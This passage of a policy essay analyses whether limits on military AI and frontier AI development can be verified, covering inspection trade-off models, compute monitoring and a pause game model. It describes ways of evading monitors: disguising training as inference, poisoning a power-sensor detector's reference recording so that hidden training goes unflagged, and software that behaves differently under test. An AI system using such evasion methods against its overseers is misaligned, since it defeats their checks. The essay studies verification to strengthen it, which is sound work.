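| c = 1, λ = 0.2 | 0.99 | Up to 0.21 | No |
| c = 5, conflict worth 1 less to each state | 0.13 | Up to 0.64 | Yes |

The safe level of inspection depends on Q, the payoff the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. At λ = 0.1, Q is about 5.8, which leaves at most 14.2 for the monitor. The monitor could get 13 + cτ from conflict, so cτ must not exceed about 1.2. At c = 1, even perfect inspection (τ = 1) stays within this limit. At c = 5, τ can be at most 0.24, but deterring the inspected state from cheating would require at least 0.45. No deal is possible once c exceeds about 3.

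The level needed also rises with c, because a monitor with a better alternative demands a larger share of the deal. This leaves less to reward the inspected state for complying.

Doubling λ to 0.2 makes both requirements harder to satisfy. A secret attempt becomes twice as likely to succeed before anyone notices, so inspection has to be almost perfect to deter it. Openly quitting the deal and arming also becomes more attractive to the inspected state, for which it is worth about 6.8. That leaves the monitor only 13.2, barely more than it could get from conflict without information from inspectors. A technology that is quicker to weaponize can therefore prevent a deal even when inspections reveal fairly little.

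In the last row, conflict is slightly worse for both states, before and after arming. The surplus from a deal doubles from 2 to 4, and a deal becomes possible even though c is still 5. Each state has more to lose if the deal collapses, so weaker inspections are enough to deter cheating, and the monitor can learn more before an attack becomes tempting. Since "conflict" in this model includes an arms race, a costlier or more dangerous race can make inspections easier to accept.

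### What an inspector of military AI could learn

For a treaty that limits the number of missiles, c may be small, because inspectors can count missiles without learning how to make them miss. It could be much higher for military AI, because some of the evidence that would prove compliance is also what an attacker needs to build an exploit.

Under a ban on drones that choose their own targets, inspectors would probably want to examine a drone's software and watch it run, because a banned drone may look identical to a permitted one. With a copy of the target-recognition model, a rival could calculate which paint patterns or decoys would fool it. The training data might show that the model was never trained on images of a certain vehicle in snow. Even a table of test results could help an enemy, who would try to recreate the conditions in which the system failed.

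*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of information that inspectors learn. The first is extra information that better procedures could hide. For example, a government can decide where an inspector goes but not which way the inspector looks, but it can point a fixed camera at one door and limit its resolution. The second is information that proves compliance but is itself the vulnerability, so no procedure can remove the trade-off between verification and security. Military AI may involve the second kind when the model or its test results are the only available proof.

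Lamberth and Scharre warn in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that inspections could expose the vulnerabilities of a state's weapons to a competitor. They add that a state could change its software after the inspectors left, a problem that older weapons mostly lacked. A single visit would prove very little. Inspectors might need devices on the weapons that report every change, which would give them permanent access to something the state wants to hide.

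A state could try to protect itself by retraining its models after each inspection, so that whatever its rival had learned would be out of date. But the inspectors' evidence would then describe software the state no longer used, which would make it weaker proof that the state was complying.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a broader version of the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it has low distinguishability and high integration. Low distinguishability means that outsiders can hardly tell its military uses from its civilian ones, so inspectors have to examine it closely. High integration means that armed forces and companies use it for many purposes, so a close examination reveals much more than whether the host is complying. Inspectors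 of a widely used AI model might learn something about every system that depends on it, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the host's tanks and aircraft.

The risk extends to data centers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that inspectors checking a data center's computing power could also learn about its hardware's vulnerabilities and its security systems. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs. A monitor might need to know how a state connects its chips and how heavily it uses them. This information could also reveal how fast the state can mobilize computing power and which sites do secret work.

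### How much of this is evidence

These authors mostly infer the danger from how AI works and from experience with other weapons. Vaynman and Volpe write that the security costs of transparency "inevitably outweigh" the benefits of restraint, but they do not measure those costs. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the result instead depends on c, how fast a state can arm, and how much both sides would lose without a deal.

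The attack experiments described earlier give a rough idea of what access is worth, but their results conflict. In RAND's test of a small image classifier, having the complete model helped the attacker only modestly, so an inspection might reveal little that a rival couldn't manage without. Physical patches worked poorly against unfamiliar detectors, which suggests that access could help a rival much more. Neither experiment measured what the information would be worth in a conflict, which is how c is defined.

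A military could in principle get a better estimate by giving one red team the access that inspectors would have, giving another only what spies could find, and comparing how badly each disrupted a real weapon system. DARPA did not design its SABER exercises to study arms control, but if they included this comparison, the results would come closer to measuring c than anything now public.

Competition over exploits probably raises c. A rival with experienced attackers and a stock of half-finished methods could do more with a brief look at a model than one with neither. Because states keep their exploits secret, the inspected state can't tell which kind of rival it faces. Two friendly countries would not have this problem, since neither expects to fight the other. This difficulty of verification therefore comes from rivalry as well as from the technology, although hostile states would face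 it even if neither was racing.

### Exploits also make cheating harder to detect

Counter-AI can also affect the other side of the trade-off. Intelligence agencies increasingly use image-recognition software to search satellite pictures, and Vaynman expects this to improve unilateral monitoring. Anything that raises τ without inspectors makes a deal easier to reach, because the monitored state does not have to reveal more.

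A state that knows how to fool its rival's software could use that knowledge to hide banned weapons. It might also corrupt the monitoring system from the start, since the monitor usually learns what permitted weapons look like at least partly from the other side's declarations. Each successful deception lowers τ, so the monitor has to ask for more intrusive inspections to compensate.

Using AI in inspections creates another difficulty. The inspected state would want proof that the software collected only what the agreement allowed. To provide it, the monitor might have to show how its software worked, which could reveal the monitor's own vulnerabilities. Data that looks harmless could also become revealing once a rival's AI combines it with other sources. Vaynman concludes that using AI for monitoring will, on balance, make agreements less likely.

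Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears spying releases less data, its rival becomes less sure that the state is complying, and the rival asks for more access. Better analysis could help the rival detect cheating, but it could also help the rival extract more secrets from the same data. Because c in the model is a ratio, better analysis helps only if it improves detection faster than it improves spying. A state also has to consider what a future system might infer from records its rival has stored.

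### Reasons to expect a milder trade-off

*Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more positive assessment, concluding that severe trade-offs can occur but that workable ones are likely for most of the agreements it studies. The trade-off depends largely on how sensitive the information is and how much irrelevant detail comes with it. If a rival's spies already know everything that an inspection would reveal, the inspection does not reduce security. However, the report concentrates on the chips and data centers used to develop AI, so its conclusion may not apply to the software inside a weapon.

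How much an inspection reveals depends on the type of limit. Inspectors could check a cap on large uncrewed submarines by counting hulls, without seeing any software. Checking that a submarine will never attack without an order would probably expose far more secrets. Technical methods might let inspectors confirm a fact about software without seeing the software itself, but Daley writes that whether monitoring of large data centers could keep secrets safe from a hostile state "remains conjecture".

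A third party could inspect each state and report only whether it was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this would avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted the inspectors to be impartial and keep secrets, but they also note that the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. An organization that held copies of several countries' military models would be an attractive target for spies.

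A large enough shared danger might also outweigh the risks of inspection. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers general AI arms control unlikely to succeed, but argues that control of superintelligence could work even with an imperfect trade-off. The last row of the worked example shows one way this could happen, since states that expect a disaster without a deal have a large surplus to protect. Ordinary targeting software is not that dangerous. A government may see it mainly as an advantage in the next war, which would leave little surplus to offset the secrets that inspectors might learn.

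### Where the model may mislead

Coe and Vaynman report that adding a modest rate of false alarms or a moderate budget for inspectors to their model would not change its main results. Only one state can arm in the basic version, but an online appendix extends the model to two states that both arm and inspect. In that version, no deal with inspectors is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either state. An agreement on military AI could therefore fail because of the country that relies on AI most, even if its rival had little to hide.

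The claim that a deal is always possible when inspections leak nothing depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that each round is short, so a state can make only a little progress before the monitor reacts. In the worked example, if the chance of success in a single round is above about 22%, even perfect inspections that leak nothing (c = 0) cannot support a deal, because one attempt would be worth making even if the monitor were certain to notice it. The assumption may be wrong for a weapon that is mostly software.

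The model also assumes that both states know all the numbers except whether the other is secretly arming. With military AI, neither would know c. The inspected state can't be sure which flaws its own models have, let alone which flaws a rival could exploit. If c were 1 but the state feared it was 5, it would refuse a safe inspection. It could also underestimate c and admit inspectors who learned far more than it expected.

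Another assumption is that expelling the inspectors restores the old balance of power. That is reasonable when what they learned quickly goes out of date, such as where troops are on a given day. But a rival that had copied an AI model would still have the copy, and the inspected state would be vulnerable until it had replaced the model everywhere.

Finally, the exact thresholds can make governments' decisions seem more precise than they are. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two governments did not reach a compromise, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

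## Whether limits on military AI can be verified

How much inspectors need to see depends on the weapon as well as on the two governments. A navy can check a limit on battleships from a distance because battleships are easy to distinguish from cargo ships. Inspectors may need to examine a drone more closely, because one that chooses its own targets may look exactly like one that does not.

### Which technologies resist arms control

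In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe set out the theory behind their later claim that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. In this zone, inspectors have to look closely because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart (low distinguishability), but a close look exposes other military secrets because the technology is widely used in both sectors (high integration). For example, inspectors who checked a civilian drone factory for armed drones would also learn how many military drones the country could build in a war.

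The difficulty of telling weapons apart from other technology can change over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American analysts could then tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

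To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five of these changed enough to count twice, which makes 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970, early space technology | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 |

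States reached agreements in both cases in the top left group and in many of the 16 cases beside it. In eight of those 16, they relied entirely on unilateral monitoring. They also accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear plants, whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart but which are fairly isolated from the rest of a country's armed forces. The five cases in the dead zone, at the bottom right, produced only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

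In the best-documented failure, American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that destroy satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviet Union wanted the Space Shuttle to count as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

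The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range missiles, in June 1979, while the satellite talks were stalling, so bad relations alone do not explain why those talks failed. But a government that wants to keep a weapon can use verification as an excuse, and the United States was developing its own anti-satellite missile.

The dataset has other weaknesses. Five cases is a small sample, and governments had no obvious reason to want a treaty against motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe also excluded enabling technologies such as electricity, which only make weapons work better, because states gain little from limiting them. They describe AI as an enabling technology, so AI as a whole would arguably have been excluded from the dataset they use to predict its future.

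They place AI in the dead zone because the signs of military use would lie deep in a system's code, and because armies and companies are coming to use AI for almost everything. They conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". That may be right for military AI in general, but a treaty would probably limit something narrower.

### A ban on weapons that target people

Some proposals would let machines attack tanks or missiles but not people. To check such a ban, an inspector would need to know which objects a weapon's software treats as targets. The same camera and processor can find a truck or a person, and public detection models already recognize both. A state could show inspectors a drone whose target list contained only vehicles, then add people to the list once the inspection ended. Changing the list would take minutes, and updating a whole fleet would take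 perhaps a few days. Battlefield evidence would be ambiguous, since a drone that attacks an occupied truck also kills the people inside.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning all small armed drones, including those that people steer, so that inspectors could look for warheads instead of examining software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles, not just the nuclear-armed ones, because negotiators could not easily verify what a missile carried.

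Armies could not evade such a ban with a software update, but soldiers could still attach a grenade to a civilian drone in an afternoon. The ban would also take away weapons that Ukraine and Russia use by the million. It would be easier to verify than a ban on targeting people, but armies would be much less willing to accept it.

### A requirement of human approval

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

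To verify that a weapon cannot fire without human approval, an inspector would examine the operator's controls and the code that enforces the requirement. That code could be very short, and a state could keep a second version of the software without it to install on the first day of a war. A drone with terminal guidance already has the camera, processor and steering software that an autonomous weapon needs. Watching the drone in flight would not show whether a person or the software chose the target, because the attack looks the same either way.

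Besides devices that report every software change, Lamberth and Scharre suggest building the approval rule into a chip that software cannot alter. To break the rule, a state would then have to replace the chips in thousands of drones. The state could still fix flaws in its target-recognition software if the approval rule sat on a separate chip. But the reporting devices could cause false alarms if a state improved its software just before a war, because its rival might mistake the change for a violation of the agreement.

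Neither method would show whether the person giving approval had exercised judgment. In the case of Lavender, an inspector could have confirmed that an officer approved each strike, but not how the officer decided.

### A cap on numbers or range

Caps on numbers most resemble older arms control. Inspectors would count vehicles and might measure their size or weight. Vaynman and Volpe found that states often restricted such inspections to protect their secrets. Under the Korean Armistice, for instance, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

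Verifying limits could work for large uncrewed submarines, because a state has to build each one in a shipyard. It would not work for small attack drones, because there are already millions of them and a factory that makes drones for farmers could make many more.

A missile's range limit is harder to evade if its engine and fuel tank are too small for it to fly farther. A small electric drone's range depends heavily on its battery, which soldiers can replace. If only a software setting keeps the drone within its permitted range, an update could remove the limit in minutes.

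A cap also limits the number of vehicles but not the quality of their AI. If better software doubled the share of drones that reached their targets, a state with 1,000 drones would gain as much as by buying another 1,000. A cap on only autonomous drones would restrict AI more directly, but a state could declare that people controlled its extra drones, and inspectors would again have to examine the software to check.

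### A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions

Lamberth and Scharre point out that a rival probably could not see whether a state was complying with a limit on AI in nuclear command. An inspector would have to examine some of the most secret computers a state owns. The United States also plans to connect its nuclear command to the wider military network, so an inspector would have to decide where nuclear command began.

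A country might violate a limit on AI in nuclear systems without making an obvious change. A person could still give the launch order while software selected which warnings that person saw. Militaries probably change nuclear systems more cautiously than drones, but outsiders would not notice a change however long it took.

Few leaders would want software to start a nuclear war without them, so a government may have little to gain from cheating on an agreement that prohibits this. An agreement that nobody is tempted to break needs less verification. But a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders may still be tempted. The Soviet Union had that fear when it put a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter into service in the 1980s, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

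### A limit on training compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A treaty could limit how much compute a state uses to train any one model, or require tests of models trained with more than a set amount. Inspectors would count specialized chips and check how they were being used. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that ordinary inspections could control weapons software, but they consider limits on access to large amounts of compute particularly attractive because a violator would need thousands of chips, not just a few smuggled ones.

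A violator could build a secret data center, spread the work over many small sites, or disguise training as inference (running a finished model for users). A software update cannot add chips to a permitted data center, but the center can switch from inference to training within minutes, so monitoring would have to be continuous.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed to reach a given score on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If that rate continued, the limit would have to fall to one-sixteenth of its original level after three years to keep the same capability out of reach. Once someone trained a forbidden model, the limit would do little to stop others from copying and running it.

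A limit on training compute would also miss many weapons, because the software that guides a small drone to its target takes far less computing power to train than a leading language model. The limit would mainly affect the large models that armed forces want for planning, intelligence and cyber operations.

### A physical test that disclosed little

Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) could use a physical test, neutron detection, to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons, some of which escape through the missile's closed container, and the SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's single warhead.

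The measurement revealed very little that would help in a war. The United States already knew how many warheads each missile carried, and the readings did not show how to build a warhead or make the missile miss. Soviet engineers also couldn't turn an SS-25 into an SS-20 with a software update after the inspectors had left. Fujimoto and Benz add that the measurement did little to disrupt military operations.

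Even so, both governments worried that inspectors would see other weapons and factories. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the treaty ended inspections after a set period and left later monitoring to the intelligence agencies.

Inspectors could detect autonomous weapons, as they detect nuclear warheads with neutron detectors, only if the forbidden behavior had some physical sign. A drone needs a camera and a sufficiently powerful processor to recognize targets, and inspectors could verify a ban on that hardware fairly easily. But armies want the same hardware for terminal guidance, and no external measurement would show whether a person or the software had picked the target.

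### Declarations, demonstrations and logs

Verification would probably start with declarations, in which each state lists its weapons, data centers or large training runs. States have exchanged similar lists for decades. A declaration doesn't prove compliance by itself, but inspectors can check it, and any undeclared site they find is clear evidence of a violation.

A state could also demonstrate a weapon, for instance by showing that a drone does not attack without approval. A demonstration requires no new technology and need not reveal any code, but it shows only how one drone behaved with the software it had that day. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and a military would have a much stronger motive to do something similar.

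Tamper-evident logs are meant to reveal whether anyone has changed a record. They rely on a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. A state can give inspectors the hash of each day's records while keeping the records themselves secret. Inspectors can later ask for one day's records and check whether they match that day's hash.

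*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check AI training. A customer reruns one recorded block of the calculation on protected hardware and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The method is meant for customers who distrust a commercial AI provider, which is a much easier case than verification between two hostile armies.

A military could log each human approval in the same way and reveal only the records of a disputed strike. The log would show whether anyone had altered an entry later, but not whether the entry was true when it was made. An inspector would also need to know that no weapon had fired without creating an entry.

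### Checking data centers

Most work on verifying AI agreements concerns data centers. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and studied how states could check rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They describe six largely independent kinds of evidence states could use.

| Evidence | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
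|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Simple versions are common, but protection against a hostile state is unsolved |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use with the declared work | Needs more research, new sensors and trusted computers for analysis |
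| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use, but effectiveness is unclear |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Has precedents, but a well-prepared liar may succeed |
| Intelligence | Agencies spy on the other state | Already in use, but effectiveness is unclear |

Baker and colleagues think the technical methods could eventually work, but that violators could probably get around them until there is substantial progress. The three methods that rely on people are closest to ready. They could also help verify limits on weapons, since a state would need programmers and technicians to secretly change the software on thousands of drones. How much these methods would reveal depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are, and soldiers in a closed society may be very reluctant to talk.

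Counting chips is fairly simple once inspectors are inside a data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes giving each chip a unique identifier and comparing a data center's expected power use with its actual use. If a site declares 10,000 chips that draw at most 700 watts each, the chips need up to 7 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. If the site uses 15 megawatts, it may contain undeclared chips. But inspectors can't count the chips in a building they don't know about, and a correct count does not show what the chips are used for.

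Power measurements may help with that too. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of electric current. The chip was supposed to run only inference or sit idle. A program that had learned what the current looked like during permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained forbidden training, even though Kimpson had disguised some of it in five ways. In a day-long test, the program caught all 188 training sessions hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

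This is the closest equivalent to the neutron detector in recent research, because an inspector attaches the sensor from outside and never sees the model. It is vulnerable to tampering with the recording of permitted work that inspectors use for comparison. Kimpson's program set its alarm level so that only 5% of the intervals in one such recording would exceed it. Adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of permitted work raised that level so much that the program missed all the training in one hidden run. The program still caught undisguised training, so testing it with a known example would not have exposed the sabotage.

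Kimpson used a small model, whereas a large data center can contain 100,000 chips, and did not test the detector against an owner who adjusted the disguise to evade it. The result justifies further research, but a government could not yet rely on the method against a determined rival.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose checking everything that enters or leaves a data center. Devices on the cables would calculate hashes of the data and send only those to the inspectors, while the owner kept the data. Inspectors could later select some records for checking at a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would find at least one with a probability of

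1 − (1 − 0.001)^3200 ≈ 96%

The design is meant to work even if neither side trusts the other. The cables carrying hashes to the inspectors would split the light signal, so the owner could see exactly what the inspectors received and confirm that no other information had leaked. The device would also alter the timing of data packets to keep the owner from using it to send hidden messages.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret training out through the monitored cables, but it would not directly stop the training. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the results out on a disk.

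A cruder option is to switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require this whenever inspectors could not tell whether chips were doing forbidden work. Inspectors can easily confirm that chips are off, but a government would have to fear AI a great deal to accept the rule for its most valuable data centers.

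### Proofs that reveal little

A more ambitious approach uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state could give its rival a hash of a targeting model, then prove, without revealing the model, that the model with that hash did not fire in any of 10,000 agreed test scenes.

Lamberth and Scharre write that methods for checking software without exposing it might solve the verification problem in future. Researchers can already produce proofs that do this for some neural networks, although producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model.

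Faster computers would not solve every problem. Passing 10,000 test scenes does not guarantee that a model will behave the same way in the next one, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "never attacks a person" that covers smoke, disguises and broken cameras. A proof also applies only to the model with a particular hash, and the drone may carry a different model.

To connect the two, the drone would need a chip that both states trusted to report its software accurately. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review of ways to check chips for hidden sabotage, which found that no single technique was good enough against a highly capable adversary. They designed their own device to work without a chip that both sides had to trust, but the design depends on a guarded building with a known set of cables.

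### What the optimists are optimistic about

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring governments or companies to expose their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, with Harack as lead author, reached fairly hopeful conclusions about data centers despite pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They see room for the United States and China to verify shared safety commitments but say the available methods vary in maturity and need further testing.

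Lamberth and Scharre mostly discuss a different problem from this literature, so they disagree with it less than they seem to. Their strongest doubts concern software inside weapons, which a state can replace after an inspection, whereas the hopeful studies concern data centers, which are large buildings full of expensive chips that inspectors can find. Lamberth and Scharre are also fairly hopeful about verifying limits on compute, and they think states could verify some limits on weapons if the limits applied to visible features such as size. This makes them more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe, and I think they are right that the choice of limit matters more than the general properties of AI.

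The success of nuclear inspections does not prove that limits on military AI can be verified. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods could inform AI inspections. Some may transfer well, but data centers that serve companies, intelligence agencies and militaries at once are much less isolated than nuclear plants, so inspecting them would reveal more sensitive information.

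Even allies such as Norway and Denmark would find it hard to verify a limit on weapons software through occasional visits, so the difficulty comes from the technology, not from an arms race. Allies could solve much of the problem by leaving monitoring devices on each other's drones and sharing the code. The United States and China could not safely do that. They could count each other's large submarines or, with better tools, monitor each other's data centers, but neither would verify the targeting software on their drones.

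## How fast AI progress shortens the time to answer cheating

Inspectors have to catch a violation early enough for the other state to respond. A navy that secretly began building a battleship needed years to finish it, so its rivals had a long time to respond. With AI, that time may be much shorter, and it may keep shrinking even while both sides obey the agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates how quickly it could shrink during a pause in the development of frontier AI, the most capable models.

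### A pause between a leader and a follower

In Gan's example, the follower's AI is six months behind the leader's. The two agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while continuing safety research. The pause begins once AI can do all the work of software engineers. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

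The agreement does not stop either country from adding chips. The amount of compute after t months is

K(t) = K₀e^(gt)

where K₀ is the amount at the start and g is the growth rate. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so g is about 0.116 and there is 16 times as much compute after two years. Research speeds up less than this, because Gan assumes it grows with the square root of compute. It therefore doubles every year.

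The follower makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, which covers everything it gets from the leader by copying methods, training on the leader's outputs or stealing models. A simplified version of its speed is

speed = a + δG

Here, a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy.

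### Why a secret advance becomes quicker

Suppose the gap is 100 points. At first the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. At that combined speed it would close the gap in six months. But if the leader has stopped, diffusion fades as the follower gets closer, and catching up takes longer:

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

With these numbers, T is about 12 months.

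If the follower obeys the agreement for a year and then cheats, the gap is still 100 points, but the follower has four times as much compute, so its own research adds 6.8 points a month instead of 3.4. It catches up in about eight months. If it waits two years before cheating, its own research adds 13.6 points a month and it catches up in about five months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the secret program, gives 8.61 and 5.74 months.

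A comparison of the two countries' best models during the pause would show the leader just as far ahead as before, but the leader would have less than half the original time to answer a secret advance.

### Why a shorter window needs more monitoring

Gan assigns a value to each outcome to find out whether the governments would keep such an agreement. Each government gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats and the other does not respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These values combine the worth of surviving and of controlling the technology, development costs, and the risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything. Gan sets that risk at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

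Monitoring has an intensity m, the average rate per month at which it would uncover an ongoing violation. The chance of catching a cheater within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater who is caught in time ends up in an ordinary race and gets 1.0. Cheating therefore does not pay if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

This requires a detection chance of at least 32%, which means mw must be at least 0.383. If the window halves, monitoring intensity has to double.

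Each government pays 27 × m for monitoring and will pay at most 1.5, which is what it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. The highest m they will accept is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. That is enough only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Would both pay? |
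|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The time to answer cheating shrinks to the critical length at month 18.9. After that, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for it. Before month 18.9, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because each government still does best by racing if it expects the other to race.

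The date changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Cooperation possible through |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
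| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Doubling the cost of monitoring raises the critical window to about 13.8 months, longer than the window at the start. Halving it extends cooperation to month 31.8, by which point the pause is so near its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

Safety research does not slow a cheater down, but it can make a pause safer. Gan assumes that the follower matches the leader's safety research only while both keep the agreement. In the model, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%. The pause is then worth more to both governments, so they are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds less than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

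### How far to trust the dates

Gan takes the follower's starting position from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

The figure for the lead has better evidence than the figure for the catch-up time, because no leader has ever stopped. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

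Gan assumes that compute grows somewhat faster than chip capacity has. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and new capacity doubles about every nine months. In the simplified formula above, a nine-month doubling would make cooperation possible for about 25 months instead of 17. However, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, slightly faster than Gan assumes, and agents may do much of the research in a secret program. Companies build much of this capacity for paying customers, so the window for cooperation between two rivals would shrink even if neither government were racing.

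The values that governments place on each outcome have much less support; Gan writes that no evidence guides the choice of how much survival and control are worth. The results also depend on the assumed risks. In the scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, and its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause eventually makes a race less deadly and the threat believable, but cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

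Gan also assumes that a cheater gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the leader's frozen position. In the model's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches expert-beating AI first, at month 39.6. The short window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful even to a follower that doesn't finish first, for instance because it could attack while it was ahead.

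Other assumptions make the dates look too generous. Monitoring that catches 32% of cheaters makes cheating a poor bet on average, but few defense ministries would accept a system that lets the other 68% succeed. Keeping the success rate below 10% would require a monitoring intensity of 0.19 at the start, at a cost of 5.2. Neither government would accept a cost above 1.5, so no agreement in the example could meet that standard.

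The model also leaves out the security risk of transparency, since it assumes that monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets. The monitoring intensity needed roughly doubles over the first two years. If that means inspectors see twice as much, a government might expel them well before month 18.9 because of what they were learning. Inspectors might also take home useful research methods, which would increase diffusion and shorten the window further. But Gan also names some omitted factors that could help, such as repeated renewals, which give each government a future agreement to lose.

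### What carries over to weapons

Gan's model applies most directly to large, general-purpose AI. The Pentagon wants to adopt new AI models within 30 days, so a country that secretly pulled ahead could soon turn its lead into a military advantage.

It applies less well to the software in a small drone, which takes little compute to train. But the time to answer cheating on a ban on autonomous drones could still shrink as each side builds more drones that can be converted. Suppose the ban permits terminal guidance, and each side has 10,000 drones with the cameras and processors needed for autonomy. A secret software update could make all 10,000 autonomous. If each side has 100,000 such drones two years later, the same update would produce a violation ten times as large, even though both sides had kept the agreement until then.

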